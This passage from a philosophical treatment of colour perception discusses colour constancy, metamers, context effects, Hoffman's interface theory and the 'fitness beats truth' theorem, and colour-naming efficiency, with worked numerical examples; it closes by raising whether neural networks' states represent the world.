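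Johnson and Wright also criticise Philipona and O'Regan's index of singularity. For three shares ordered so that a ≥ b ≥ c, the index is the larger of a/b and b/c, with some rescaling. This ratio is 2.2 for the shares (0.4, 0.22, 0.1) and 2.5 for (1, 1, 0.4), so the second surface counts as more singular although its smallest share is further from zero. Johnson and Wright also object that the index stays the same when all three shares are multiplied by the same number. Philipona and O'Regan seem to have the better case on this point. A surface that reflects half as much light in the same proportions is darker, but there is no obvious reason why it should also be more singular.

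Johnson and Wright's doubts about the survey are harder to dismiss. Only 38 of the 110 languages have basic words for all four pure hues. Of about 2,640 participants, 668 chose the most popular red chip, 752 the yellow, 351 the green and 253 the blue, compared with 2,048 for white and 1,988 for black. The peak of singularity for blue is also two chips away from the survey's peak, not one as Philipona and O'Regan had claimed, and they offered no statistical measure of the agreement. Still, the chart has 320 coloured chips, so it would be surprising if four peaks fell that close to the popular choices by chance. Johnson and Wright say that the conclusions may be true but need more justification.

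The later work by Witzel, Cinotti and O'Regan answers one worry, that singularities are an accident of human cones. This makes singularities a better candidate than Churchland's waves for something a scientist could find without first studying human vision. But they would fix only a few landmarks, because most surfaces are not singular. The shares also describe how a surface alters the light reaching a given set of sensors, so they don't supply the single physical feature that Churchland wanted for every class of metamers.

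## How context changes what a coarse state tracks

Byrne and Hilbert have to name a light to define their types of reflectance, and Churchland's waves can't explain why two surfaces match in one light and differ in another. Both difficulties arise because the eye never receives reflectance, r, on its own, but only multiplied by the light that falls on the surface, e, at each wavelength λ:

c(λ) = r(λ) × e(λ)

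*Color Constancy* (Foster, 2011) explains that we can't work out r from c without knowing e. In the two-band world, we can write a light as its units in the short and long bands. Surface A, which reflects shares of 0.2 and 0.6, sends (0.4, 0.6) to the eye under the light (2, 1). A surface that reflects shares of 0.4 and 0.6 sends the same under the light (1, 1). Even a perfect instrument that measured only the reflected light couldn't tell these cases apart. Looking at the lamp doesn't fully solve the problem, because the eye reduces the lamp's spectrum to three numbers too.

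The light also affects which surfaces match. The sensor that adds up both bands gave 0.8 for A and B under equal light. Under the light (2, 1), the readings are:

- A: (2 × 0.2) + (1 × 0.6) = 1.0
- B: (2 × 0.4) + (1 × 0.4) = 1.2

Under the new light, A no longer matches B. It now matches a surface C, whose short and long shares are 0.3 and 0.4, because both give 1.0. Under equal light, A gave 0.8 and C gave 0.7. If s and l are a surface's short and long shares, A's coarse class contains every surface with s + l = 0.8 under equal light and every surface with 2s + l = 1.0 under the new light.

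### Dividing out the light

An eye can allow for the light by comparing a surface with its surroundings. The simplest correction, which goes back to the physiologist Johannes von Kries, divides each cone's response by the same type of cone's response to the surroundings. Suppose that an eye has one sensor for each band, and that A hangs on a wall that reflects 0.8 in both:

| | Light (1, 1) | Light (2, 1) |
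|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2, 0.6 | 0.4, 0.6 |
| Wall | 0.8, 0.8 | 1.6, 0.8 |
| A divided by wall | 0.25, 0.75 | 0.25, 0.75 |

The light multiplies both responses, so it cancels in their ratio. This leaves A's reflectance relative to the wall's, which is a fact about the two surfaces. Since this wall reflects both bands equally, the ratios also correctly show that A reflects three times as much in the long band as in the short.

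The correction goes wrong if the surroundings aren't neutral. On a wall with shares of 0.4 and 0.8, A's ratios are 0.5 and 0.75 in any light, so A seems to reflect twice as much short-band light as before. Many models assume that the average of a scene is grey, which Foster says is often false. Others assume that the brightest patch is white, or use glossy highlights, which usually have the colour of the light. When experimenters designed scenes where the average and the brightest patch implied different lights, the average had more influence on viewers' estimates, except in patterns with very few patches.

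Dividing by the wall's reading also fails if a sensor responds to a wide range of wavelengths. A sensor that adds up both bands reads 1.6 from the neutral wall under equal light and 2.4 under the light (2, 1). B's ratio to the wall is 0.5 under both lights, but A's falls from 0.5 to 0.42. No other formula based on the surface and wall readings would fix this. Under the second light, A and C both give 1.0 beside the same wall, so any such formula gives the same result for both, although their readings differed under equal light.

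Real cones lie between these two cases, since their ranges overlap but aren't identical. *Mechanisms of human color constancy underpinning stable visual perception* reports that natural lights and surfaces have broad spectra, which keeps the ratio of a cone type's responses to two surfaces constant when the light changes. Division can fail badly under strongly coloured lamps. *Rethinking Colour Constancy* reports that for some sheets of paper under blue and green lamps, division predicted colours that no light can have.

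Seeing a surface in more than one light can recover the split between the bands that a single reading loses, provided that the viewer knows what the lights were. A's two readings give s + l = 0.8 and 2s + l = 1.0. Subtracting the first equation from the second gives s = 0.2, so l = 0.6.

### How constant colours are in experiments

*Colour constancy* is the tendency of a surface to keep its apparent colour when the light on it changes. It matters to objectivity because a state that changed with every change of light could hardly be about the surface. According to *Perceptual constancy*, the philosopher Tyler Burge treats such constancies as a test of whether a state represents anything objective.

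To measure constancy, experimenters typically show a viewer a paper under one light and ask for a match under another. On a chart of colours, let a be the distance between the light that the paper reflects in the first case and in the second. Let b be the distance between the viewer's match and a perfect one, which would be the same paper under the second light. The *constancy index* is

CI = 1 − b/a

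A viewer who picks the same paper has b = 0 and scores 1. A viewer who ignores the change of light and picks whatever sends the same light to the eye as before has b = a and scores 0.

Foster (2017), in *Table of Color Constancy Indices and Experimental Methods*, collects results that run from 0.11 to 0.97. Much of the spread comes from what the experimenters asked. Some told viewers to match the patch's appearance (its hue and saturation, and sometimes its brightness), while others told them to make it look like a piece of the same paper:

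| Set-up | Match the appearance | Match the paper |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern of patches on a screen (1986) | 0.20 | 0.52 |
| One patch in a grey surround on a screen (1991) | 0.11 | 0.35 |
| Pattern of patches on a screen (1999) | 0.23 | 0.79 |
| Real papers, with time to adapt to each light (1996) | 0.56 | 0.69 |

In *Color Constancy as Counterfactual*, Cohen argues that the usual definition of constancy ignores half of these data. When a coffee cup stands partly in sunlight and partly in shadow, people judge that its two regions are alike in colour, yet they can easily tell them apart. So it's misleading to say just that the apparent colour stays the same. Cohen proposes that people matching papers make a counterfactual judgment about whether the two regions would look alike in the same light. The visual system would work this out from appearances that differ, so matching appearances should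 be quicker and easier than matching papers. Cohen cites results from the 1986 study that confirm this.

Scores also depend on which index is used. The *Brunswick ratio* counts only how far the viewer's match moves in the right direction, divided by a. Suppose a perfect match would move 10 units, and the viewer's match moves 8 units in that direction and 6 units sideways. The Brunswick ratio is 0.8, but b is √(2² + 6²) ≈ 6.3, so the constancy index is 0.37. Reeves, in *The rosy-fingered dawn*, describes a viewer who averaged 78 per cent on the index and 95 per cent on the ratio, and calls the 95 per cent a gross exaggeration because most of the viewer's matches fell well short.

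The highest scores come from ordinary surroundings. Gegenfurtner, Weiss and Bloj (2024), in *Color constancy in real-world settings*, asked 16 people to bring in familiar objects, such as a scarf or a sweater, and took the objects away. The participants sat in an office with daylight or coloured filters on the windows and chose from 1,600 colour chips the one that best matched their object. Under the filters, 90 per cent of choices were the chip chosen in daylight or a close neighbour. The average Brunswik ratio was 94 per cent. The researchers prefer this ratio to the constancy index because random errors always lower the index, even if a viewer is right on average. The typical error was about as large as they would expect from memory alone, so the participants used colour to identify objects almost as well as possible.

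### Whether a surface has a colour of its own

Alexander Logvinenko and his co-authors argue in *Rethinking Colour Constancy* that metamers make true constancy impossible, however well the viewer knows the light. Their argument can be set out in four steps:

1. Suppose that each surface has a colour of its own and each light has a colour of its own, and that together these fix how the surface looks.
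2. Then two surfaces that look the same in one light have the same colour, so they must look the same in every light.
3. But some surfaces that match in one light differ in another, as A and B do.
4. So colour doesn't belong to a surface. It belongs to a pair made up of a surface and a light.

They also calculated how large the effect could be. They took a flat grey that reflects half the light at every wavelength and considered every possible surface that would match it under a green lamp. Under neutral light, the colours of these surfaces span a range that includes 223 of the 1,600 papers in a Munsell collection, with hues from all around the hue circle. If the lamp is yellow instead, the range includes only one paper.

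These are limits on what could happen, which the researchers found using artificial profiles that change abruptly at five wavelengths. Gegenfurtner and colleagues calculated the same kind of range for their participants' objects and found no correlation between its size and how constant the object's colour was. Constancy was worst under the reddish filter, for which the ranges were smallest on average. Logvinenko and his co-authors reply that the problem can arise without an exact match, since a change of light also separates surfaces that merely looked similar. That is true, but it doesn't show that ordinary surfaces separate by anything like the calculated amounts.

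A reflectance theorist can accept this evidence and reject step 2, which moves from how surfaces look to what colour they are. Byrne and Hilbert could define a colour as the set of surfaces with s + l = 0.8. A and B remain in that set under the light (2, 1), but they look different because the sensor now responds to 2s + l. Churchland instead identifies colours with whole profiles, so on his view A and B were never the same colour and only looked the same under the first light.

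Both replies are consistent, so the argument doesn't prove that surfaces have no colours of their own. It does show that no visual system with three types of cone could identify the same sets of surfaces in every light. Byrne and Hilbert therefore have to say that colour experience is sometimes wrong in lights other than the one in their definition, and they need a reason for choosing that light.

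Logvinenko and his co-authors accept that people can match colours across lights. In one experiment they reanalysed, four viewers looked for a given paper among 20 coloured ones, a grey and a black. The viewers chose the same paper in 92 to 93 per cent of trials when the light was the same, and in 77 to 80 per cent when one light was neutral and the other yellow. The researchers think people match one whole palette to another, white to white and yellow to yellow, even though a particular surface may change its place in the palette. For example, a chip that looks pure yellow in neutral light can look greenish yellow in coloured light.

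### Neighbours and woven cloth

Isaac (2009) argues in *Prospects for Naturalizing Color* that Churchland's map would fail even if the lighting were held constant. Two lights that match in one surround still match when both are moved to another. But a single light generally looks different in different surrounds, and so does a surface. Churchland's map gives each surface one place, fixed by its reflectance profile, whereas the viewer's state also depends on the profiles of neighbouring surfaces.

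A realist could require the surface to fill a large part of the visual field, so that its neighbours have little effect. Isaac replies that how much of the field a surface fills depends on the viewer's distance. This brings the viewer back into a definition that was supposed to exclude them. The requirement also fails to give every object a single colour. A cloth finely woven from blue and yellow threads is striped up close, where each thread fills enough of the field to meet the requirement. From further away, the whole cloth meets it, and the cloth is green.

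The cloth is less of a problem for realists than Isaac suggests. Suppose the threads have shares of (0.8, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.8) and cover equal areas. The cloth as a whole then reflects (0.5, 0.5), and this average is as much a physical fact as the profile of each thread. A realist can say that the threads have their colours and the cloth has another, much as a beach can be smooth although it consists of angular grains. The realist does have to give up the idea that a spot on the cloth has the same colour however large an area we consider.

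The effect of neighbours is harder to explain away, because changing a surface's neighbours doesn't change its reflectance at any scale. If a grey patch looks pinkish beside green and greenish beside pink, at least one of these appearances must be wrong on Churchland's account. Isaac compares this with the moon, which looks larger near the horizon. We can say that the moon's size hasn't changed because we can measure it without relying on how it looks. But Churchland's only test for his way of sorting surfaces is whether it matches how people see colours. The visual system uses context to keep an apple's colour steady from noon to twilight, and this same use of context prevents the test from giving unusual objects a single colour.

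Isaac proposes a weaker version of Churchland's project, with two parts. One is a mapping between the internal states and some range of variation in the environment. The other is a detailed account of the causal process that produces the mapping, including how the visual system uses context. Churchland has worked on the causal part too, using the model with green/red, blue/yellow and white/black cells. Isaac objects that its makers tuned this model to fit colour experience, and that nobody has yet explained in detail how it relates to the brain's wiring. Recordings from monkeys' brains match the green/red and blue/yellow cells only loosely, and show no clear group of white/black cells.

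The weaker programme leaves open whether colours are real, so someone who thinks that colours exist only in experience can accept both the mapping and the causal account. That helps if the aim is to describe what colour states carry information about, but it doesn't explain when those states are accurate. A bird whose internal states were wired to berries at random would also have a mapping and a causal process, and we couldn't tell from either when its states were wrong.

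### Three readings of a state that depends on context

Suppose that A hangs on the wall with shares of 0.4 and 0.8, so that its ratios are 0.5 and 0.75 instead of the 0.25 and 0.75 that it has on a neutral wall. There are at least three ways to read the viewer's state:

| Reading | What the state is about | When it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation | The surface, as a standard context would reveal it | Whenever the actual context moves the state away from its standard value |
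| Relation | The surface together with its present light and surroundings | Only when the visual system malfunctions |
| Joint reading | The surface, once the viewer's state for the context is taken into account | When the viewer is wrong about the context or fails to allow for it |

If the neutral wall is the standard, the state is false on the first reading. It is true on the relational reading, because A reflects half as much as its neighbour in the short band and three quarters as much in the long. On the joint reading, whether the state is true depends on what the viewer takes the wall to be like. A viewer who knows the wall's shares can multiply them by the ratios to get A's own shares, which are 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 in the short band and 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6 in the long, but one who assumes that the wall is neutral will be wrong about A.

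Hilbert and Tye favour the first reading. They argue from constancy that colours are types of reflectance, and they treat failures of constancy as misperception. Cohen objects that this is circular. If steady appearances are evidence that colour doesn't depend on the light, then changing appearances should be evidence that it does. We can dismiss the changes as errors only if we already know that colour doesn't depend on the light. This is a good objection to their argument, but a theory of content could supply a standard context in another way, for example by showing that colour vision helped our ancestors mainly in daylight. Because daylight varies, this standard would be a range of lights.

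Cohen thinks constancy is fully compatible with colours that depend on the light. This view is a version of the relational reading, which explains why people can tell the sunlit part of the cup from the shaded part and needs no standard light. But the reading makes error too rare, because we could turn any illusion into a correct perception by adding the surroundings to the content, just as we could excuse a bird that eats a bead by adding beads to its list. It also doesn't explain how someone recognises a sweater in a different room, where both the light and the surroundings have changed.

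The joint reading explains recognition better, and it fits the idea of accuracy at low resolution. Suppose the sensor that adds up both bands gives 1.0 for A, and the viewer knows the light is (2, 1). Together, these states represent that 2s + l = 1.0, which is true of both A and C. Under equal light, the viewer would learn that s + l = 0.8, which is also true of A. The light determines which coarse fact the viewer learns, but each fact is about the surface and remains true when the light changes. When A stops matching B, the viewer has made an error only if they had concluded from the match that the two would look alike in every light.

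This reading assumes that viewers have information about the context and use it. Chirimuuta (2008), in *Reflectance realism and colour constancy*, examines whether vision science supports that assumption. Hilbert said that his theory would fail if the visual system couldn't recover reflectance, and he cited an algorithm by Laurence Maloney and Brian Wandell that recovers it. With three types of cone, the algorithm is exact only if every reflectance profile is a weighted sum of the same two curves. Later studies found that viewers could distinguish images of natural scenes from the originals unless the images used more than five curves. But Hilbert needs only approximate recovery, and shadows and highlights may provide information that the algorithm doesn't use.

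Whether people actually work out the light and allow for it is a separate question, which Robilotto and Zaidi tested with four grey cups, two in bright light and two in dim light. Three were the same shade, and viewers had to find the odd one out. Suppose the matching cups reflect 0.4 of the light, the odd one reflects 0.3, and the bright light is twice as strong as the dim one. If the odd cup is in the bright light, the bright pair sends 0.4 and 0.3 units to the eye, and the dim pair sends 0.2 each. Someone who allows for the light will choose correctly, but someone who picks the cup whose brightness stands out most will wrongly choose the one sending 0.4 units. Most viewers' errors fitted the second strategy. Two viewers did seem to allow for the difference in light, but they overestimated it.

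Maloney's group got a different result with a computer-generated scene, in which viewers judged the shade of a grey rectangle as its angle to a lamp changed. On average, the viewers corrected for about half the effect of the angle. Their errors fitted a model in which viewers work out where the lamp is and allow for it, but underestimate its strength relative to the general light.

Chirimuuta points out that neither group can test its model on the other's data, and that the groups disagree about what counts as vision. Maloney treats vision as the recovery of physical properties such as reflectance, which is close to Hilbert's view. Robilotto and Zaidi focus on sensory qualities such as brightness, and suspect that viewers who estimate the light are making a further inference outside vision proper. Hilbert therefore can't cite Maloney's work as neutral evidence for his theory. Chirimuuta allows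 that one approach may eventually predict the results of many experiments better than the other, and thinks Hilbert would have scientific support if Maloney's did.

The joint reading doesn't always depend on that outcome, because an animal can allow for the light without calculating what it is. Zaidi has proposed a method that identifies the same surfaces under two lights by comparing the order of their signals, without estimating reflectance. *Misidentifying illuminant changes in natural scenes due to failures in relational colour constancy* discusses a similar possibility, that people rely on the relations between surfaces' colours staying the same even when the colours themselves seem to change. The joint reading does require that the context affect how the viewer uses the state. By Shea's test, which is based on what explains success, Gegenfurtner's participants meet this requirement,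 since they could hardly have chosen nearly the same chips in five different lights without allowing for the light in some way. Most of the viewers who compared the grey cups don't seem to meet it, and their states in that task may have represented only how bright each cup looked.

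## Whether usefulness rather than accuracy shapes coarse categories

Shea's test depends on what explains an animal's success, and Hatfield judges colour vision by what it is for. Both assume that a useful state is useful because it tracks something. But natural selection favours accuracy only when it helps animals survive and reproduce, so a coarse category might serve an animal's needs without matching anything in its surroundings.

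### Akins on the sense of temperature

Churchland treated temperature as a physical quantity that people plainly learn about through sensations of warmth and cold. Akins (1996), in *Of sensory systems and the “aboutness” of mental states*, argues that the skin is a poor thermometer if the senses are supposed to describe objective features of the world, as most philosophers who try to explain mental content assume. If you hold one hand in warm water and the other in cold, then put both in tepid water, the hand from the warm water feels colder. The signal also depends on how many receptors a patch of skin has. Each receptor responds most strongly at one temperature and less on either side of it, so two different temperatures can produce the same response.

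Akins calls such senses "narcissistic" because their signals depend on the animal's own interests. She suggests that many of them may not be about anything in the usual way.

The evidence shows that these signals are not simple readings of temperature, but they might still represent objective facts, such as that a patch of skin is cooling fast or is close to being damaged. These are facts about the animal, so a theorist who wants the senses to describe the wider world has to explain how the animal gets from them to facts about its surroundings.

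### A useful class that breaks the order

A receptor that responds the same way to temperatures on both sides of a peak may still be well designed. Suppose an animal drinks from pools containing 1 to 6 units of salt, with each amount equally common. Too little or too much salt is bad for it, and the benefits of the six amounts, from least to most salt, are 1, 3, 6, 6, 3 and 1. The animal has only two internal states to represent the pools.

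If it divides them into low and high, the average payoffs are:

- {1,2,3}: (1 + 3 + 6) / 3 ≈ 3.33
- {4,5,6}: (6 + 3 + 1) / 3 ≈ 3.33

Knowing which half a pool belongs to tells the animal nothing about its average payoff. If it separates the middle quantities from the rest, the averages are:

- {3,4}: (6 + 6) / 2 = 6
- {1,2,5,6}: (1 + 3 + 3 + 1) / 4 = 2

The two codes are equally coarse, but only the low/high split preserves order, since every quantity in its upper class exceeds every quantity in its lower one. In the more useful code, the class {1,2,5,6} contains quantities both below and above those in {3,4}. That code is therefore inaccurate if accuracy at low resolution requires the order of the states to match the order of the quantities.

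The example exaggerates the advantage of the payoff-based code, because the low/high split is the worst of the order-preserving ones. Cutting between 2 and 3 gives average payoffs of 2 and 4, so an animal can preserve order and still learn something useful, though it would do better with {3,4} as a category.

### Hoffman's evolutionary games

The cognitive scientist Donald Hoffman has built a general theory on this kind of case. His *interface theory of perception* compares experience to a computer desktop, where the colour and position of an icon help the user but don't resemble anything in the machine. Mark, Marion and Hoffman (2010), in *Natural selection and veridical perceptions*, tested the idea with simulated contests. ("Veridical" is the vision scientists' word for accurate.)

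In the simplest game, three territories each hold between 1 and 100 units of food, with every amount equally likely. Players meet in pairs and take one territory each. One type of player, "truth", sees the exact amounts. The other, "simple", sees green if a territory's food exceeds some threshold and red if it doesn't, and takes a green territory if there is one. Simple chooses first, on the assumption that seeing less takes less time. Each bit of information a player uses also reduces its payoff. Simple needs 3 bits, one per territory, while truth needs 3 × log₂ 100 ≈ 20.

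Simple does best with a threshold of 100/√3, or about 58. The chance that all three territories are then red is 0.58³ ≈ 0.195, in which case simple gets 29.5 units on average. Otherwise it gets 79.5. Its expected food is therefore

0.195 × 29.5 + 0.805 × 79.5 ≈ 69.7

A player who saw perfectly and chose first would average 75.5. The simple strategy averages 92 per cent of that using 15 per cent of the information, and it drives the truth strategy to extinction for most thresholds. This is a good argument for coarse perception, but not for inaccurate perception. Mark and colleagues themselves point out that the simple strategy's states preserve order, because every green amount exceeds every red one.

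The game that matters more has payoffs like those of the salty pools. The payoff peaks at 50 units and falls away on either side along a bell curve. Truth now meets two players with three categories each. One has to keep its categories in order of quantity. The other sorts amounts by payoff, so that a low amount and a high one can share a category. Before costs, the average payoffs were:

| Player | Against order-preserving | Against payoff-based | Against truth |
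|---|---|---|---|
| Order-preserving, 3 categories | 60.15 | 59.05 | 58.11 |
| Payoff-based, 3 categories | 63.19 | 61.77 | 60.83 |
| Truth | 65.72 | 64.46 | 63.43 |

When information is free, the truth strategy beats the other two. The payoff-based strategy takes over once the truth strategy's costs reach about 4.3 per cent of its expected payoff. That threshold falls to 2.8 per cent with 30 territories, and to 0.5 per cent with three territories that each hold 30 resources, because exact perception then requires far more information.

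Truth's defeat again shows only that detail can reduce a player's payoff by more than it adds. Comparing the two coarse players is more informative because they have the same number of categories and the same deductions from their payoffs. The payoff-based player earns about 5 per cent more and drives the order-preserving one to extinction.

Mark and colleagues claim only that selection can eliminate accurate perception. They also list what their games leave out, including learning and changing environments. Hoffman's *The Interface Theory of Perception* (2016) makes the stronger claim that accurate perceptions are never fitter than equally complex ones tuned to fitness. If the payoffs are fixed, this is close to true by definition, because the best code for earning payoffs can't earn less than one that must also preserve order.

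### The "fitness beats truth" theorem

In *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception* (2020), Prakash, Stephens, Hoffman and colleagues replaced simulations with a proof. They compare two strategies for choosing between territories. Both strategies have the same internal states and use the same information: the probability of each condition of the world given each state, and the fitness payoff of each condition. The "truth" strategy finds the most probable condition for each state and compares the payoffs of those conditions. The "fitness-only" strategy compares each state's average payoff across all possible conditions, weighted by their probabilities.

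Suppose that an animal sees one red territory and one green one:

| State | Possible conditions | Payoff of the most probable | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 40% pays 6, 30% pays 1, 30% pays 1 | 6 | 3.0 |
| Green | 40% pays 4, 30% pays 5, 30% pays 5 | 4 | 4.6 |

The truth strategy chooses red and earns 3.0 on average, while fitness-only chooses green and earns 4.6. According to the theorem, fitness-only does consistently better.

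This result is correct, but it concerns decisions more than perception. Both strategies start from the same internal states, and the fitness-only strategy also requires knowing how those states relate to conditions in the world. An animal with a detailed and accurate model of its surroundings could use the fitness-only strategy. The truth strategy loses because an animal using it acts on a single best guess and ignores the chance that the guess is wrong.

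The theorem counts against the view in vision science that the visual system infers the most probable scene and passes only that on. Prakash and colleagues chose their truth strategy to represent this view, since picking the most probable scene gives the best chance of being right. But a defender of accurate perception needn't hold that animals discard everything except their best guess. The theorem therefore adds little to the case of the salty pools, where the internal states differ.

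### Whether a payoff class is about the world

The challenge depends on three claims: selection favours the most useful code, that code usually fails to preserve the world's structure, and a code that fails to preserve that structure is inaccurate. Few would dispute the first claim. Critics object to the other two.

According to a reply on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports (2019), the payoff-based player is accurate because it represents payoffs correctly. On this view, the game compares accuracy about payoffs with accuracy about quantities, in a world designed so that one doesn't guarantee the other, and accurate representation wins either way.

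The example of the salty pools supports this reply. The pools with 3 or 4 units of salt form an objective class, like the parcels that fit through a letterbox, although a chemist would have no reason to pick it out. The reply also still allows for error, unlike widening a class to cover every mistake. If the animal treats a pool with 6 units as a good one, it is wrong about how much the pool will benefit it. This would also be an error under theories that base content on biological function, since on those theories a state is correct only when the condition that made it useful holds.

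Hoffman's side can answer that a payoff depends on the organism as well as the world. Prakash and colleagues treat fitness as depending on the condition of the world, the organism, its current state and the kind of action it is taking. An amount of salt that helps a thirsty animal might harm another. If so, an animal that perceives only payoffs perceives how the world affects it, much as Akins said of the skin.

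The answer is right about what such a state leaves out, but that omission doesn't make the state false. If the animal, its condition and its action are held fixed, the payoff depends only on the pool. If they vary, the state can still be true of the animal and the pool together. The defender of accuracy has to give up the claim that the state is about quantity as such, or that the order of the states matches the order of quantities.

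The games don't support Hoffman's boldest claim, that even space and time may have little basis in reality. Every game assumes a world of territories and ordered quantities and measures how well a player's states match it, so a result about which quantities share a category can't show that there are no quantities.

### Several goals at once

The claim that the code with the highest payoff fails to preserve structure depends on there being a single, fixed payoff. Berke, Walter-Terrill and colleagues point out in *Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations* (2022) that animals use the same perceptions for many purposes. A person might want a stick for kindling, for self-defence or for a walk. If the stick looks the same whatever the goal, a code made for one purpose will often work badly for another.

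The pools show why. Suppose that what matters is the salt in the pool plus the salt already in the animal's body. An animal with a medium reserve has the same payoffs as before. With a high reserve it does best with 1 or 2 units, and with a low reserve it needs 5 or 6. The three conditions are equally common. The animal knows its reserve, always finds a pool of each class, and drinks from the class that pays more on average:

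| Split | Medium reserve (1, 3, 6, 6, 3, 1) | High reserve (6, 6, 3, 1, 0, 0) | Low reserve (0, 0, 1, 3, 6, 6) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {3,4} from the rest | 6 | 3 | 3 | 4.00 |
| {1,2,3} from {4,5,6} | 3.33 | 5 | 5 | 4.44 |
| {1,2} from {3,4,5,6} | 4 | 6 | 4 | 4.67 |

Six quantities can be divided into two classes in 31 ways, five of which preserve order. All five score at least 4.33, while the best of the other 26 scores 4.25. The low/high split is useless for one of the three goals, but across all three combined it scores higher than the split that separates 3 and 4 from the other quantities.

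Berke and colleagues found the same effect in simulated evolution. Each agent assigned one of two colours to each of 11 quantities and used the same assignment for every task. For each task, the agent was given the payoffs and chose the colour with the higher average payoff. Successful agents had more offspring, with occasional mutations. The researchers ran 1,000 simulations for each number of tasks and counted an assignment as veridical if a single cut-off separated the red quantities from the green.

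With one task, the most common code after 1,500 generations was veridical in 8 per cent of simulations, which largely reproduces Hoffman's result. The share rose to 12 per cent with five tasks, more than half with 200, and 97 per cent with 2,000. With two tasks whose payoff curves overlapped by only about a tenth, veridical codes won in every simulation. When the two curves overlapped by half, veridical codes won in 91 per cent. The researchers had excluded payoffs that simply rise or fall with quantity, because those favour order-preserving codes from the start.

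According to Berke and colleagues, Hoffman and Manish Singh wrote in 2012 that there was "no principled reason why" having more fitness functions should produce accurate perception, and left the question open until someone modelled it. The simulations now provide a reason, at least for payoffs that change gradually with quantity. If neighbouring quantities had unrelated payoffs, preserving their order would bring no benefit.

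An interface theorist could still say that perception changes with the goal, so that an animal has one interface for eating and another for fighting. Berke and colleagues reply that perception doesn't seem to work this way. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, for example, two equal lines still look unequal after the viewer has measured them. They admit that psychologists dispute how far goals and beliefs can alter perception, and they say their conclusion depends on the answer. They also accept that an animal with more dimensions of perception than tasks could use a separate dimension for each task, and that a dung beetle may have so few goals that the interface theory fits it.

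The conclusion that people "perceive the world as it is" is too strong. With 2,000 tasks, 82 per cent of the surviving agents divided the quantities into a group of five and a group of six, so they couldn't tell 1 from 5. These agents evolved an accurate but coarse ordering, which supports the claim that perception is accurate at low resolution, but not that it represents the world in detail.

Manolo Martínez's *Usefulness Drives Representations to Truth* (2019) gives a different argument against the same claim. He argues that Hoffman's case works only for animals that respond to a single cue. An animal that works out what is useful by combining separate pieces of information must first represent how things are. The drinking animal is an example, because it gets information about its reserve and the pool's salt through different routes, and neither alone determines the payoff. A state that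 represented only "good pool" could not be combined with information about the reserve to give the right answer, but a state that represented quantity could.

Selection for payoff still shapes the combined picture, so Hoffman's defenders could reply that it is only a larger interface. But that origin doesn't imply that the picture is inaccurate. In the example, the two-state codes with the highest payoff all track quantity.

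Angelucci and colleagues argue in *Does Evolution Favor Accurate Perception* that when the environment changes, gathering information about it that has no apparent present use raises fitness, up to a point. They suggest that this holds even when the competing strategy uses the same number of bits, which answers the objection that accuracy wins only when extra detail requires no extra resources.

### About a thousand distinguishing signs

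The games stipulate their payoffs, but for colour we can estimate how fine a useful category could be from measured lights and surfaces. In *Colors and Things*, Koenderink, van Doorn and Gegenfurtner (2020) distinguish two uses of colour. Seeing where one surface ends and another begins requires only that neighbouring colours look different. Recognising a ripe berry by its colour requires that the colour look much the same each time one sees it.

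People can tell apart one to ten million colours when they see them side by side, but most of these differences are too unstable to serve as signs. To find out how many are stable enough, the researchers started with a colour under standard daylight and built a reflectance profile that would produce it. They altered the profile in ways that are invisible in that light but plausible for natural materials. They then computed the colour under a randomly generated daylight, dividing by the response to a white surface to correct for the change in light. Repeating this many times gave a cloud of colours around the original.

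On average, a cloud filled 0.000417 of the space of surface colours, so about 2,400 clouds would fit in the whole space. If only daylight changed, about 20,000 would fit, but metamerism reduces that number roughly eightfold. The researchers estimated the number of useful signs at about a thousand.

The estimate is rough because the researchers had no data on how often hunter-gatherers met each material or how much it mattered to them. They also made the invisible differences between profiles as large as physics allows, which lowers the count. But the estimate agrees with an experiment in which 50 observers reproduced colours without seeing the original and the copy side by side, and distinguished about a thousand. The sizes of people's errors therefore match the calculation, although the detailed pattern of those errors doesn't clearly match it.

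Koenderink and colleagues also hold that colours are not, strictly speaking, properties of objects. One could design artificial roses, artificial violets and two lamps so that the roses look red and the violets blue under one lamp, and the reverse under the other. A real daisy would look white under both. A reflectance theorist will reply, as before, that an object can look different without changing colour. The researchers consider the case irrelevant to daily life, because natural lights and surfaces have smooth spectra that vary independently of each other.

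Red is a useful sign of a ripe berry only because the berry's reflectance, coarsely described, produces much the same internal state in the viewer under many kinds of daylight. Its usefulness therefore depends on tracking that reflectance. A finer set of signs would be less reliable because it would respond to differences in the light and to hidden differences between reflectance profiles. The coarseness of color categories results partly from how lights and surfaces vary, and not only from the viewer's needs.

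### Colour words as compressions

Languages sort colours far more coarsely still, often into about a dozen words or fewer. Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient compression in color naming and its evolution*, asked whether these vocabularies are good compromises between two aims. *Complexity* is the information that a word carries about exactly which colour the speaker has in mind. *Accuracy* is the information that the word gives the listener about the colour meant. More complex vocabularies can be more accurate, but they are harder to use. An ideal vocabulary minimises

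complexity − β × accuracy

where β sets how much accuracy is worth.

The four kinds of berry show how this works. Imagine a word for each class, with accuracy measured as information about sweetness:

| Vocabulary | Complexity (bits) | Accuracy (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| One word for all four kinds | 0 | 0 |
| {1,2} and {3,4} | 1 | 0.390 |
| {1,3} and {2,4} | 1 | 0.007 |
| A word for each kind | 2 | 0.405 |

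Grouping {1,2} and {3,4} uses one bit efficiently, while grouping {1,3} and {2,4} wastes it. A second bit adds only about 0.014 to accuracy. So among vocabularies that give each kind exactly one word, the best has two words when β is between about 2.6 and 70.

Zaslavsky and colleagues found that the colour vocabularies they examined came close to the theoretical limit. This is good evidence that colour words are not arbitrary, and that a small vocabulary can be an efficient one. (Researchers have applied similar measures of compression to language models.)

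The study measured accuracy in a colour space based on how similar colours look to people, so metamers count as the same colour. A vocabulary could therefore compress human colour experience almost perfectly even if that experience matched nothing outside the viewer, and the result is not evidence that colour words match divisions among surfaces.

Efficiency also does not select a single set of classes, since a language with few colour words and one with many can both be close to the limit, with different values of β. The best grouping depends on what the words are for, as it did when the birds' target changed from sweetness to stones. Testing whether colour words follow structure in the world would require measuring how accurately they convey reflectance, or something that reflectance indicates, such as ripeness.

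## Whether these accounts of representation apply to neural networks

Efficient colour words may still match nothing outside the viewer. The same doubt applies to networks that learn from text, which are a step further from the world because they learn from what people have written about it. Their internal states might match the things people describe, or only the descriptions.

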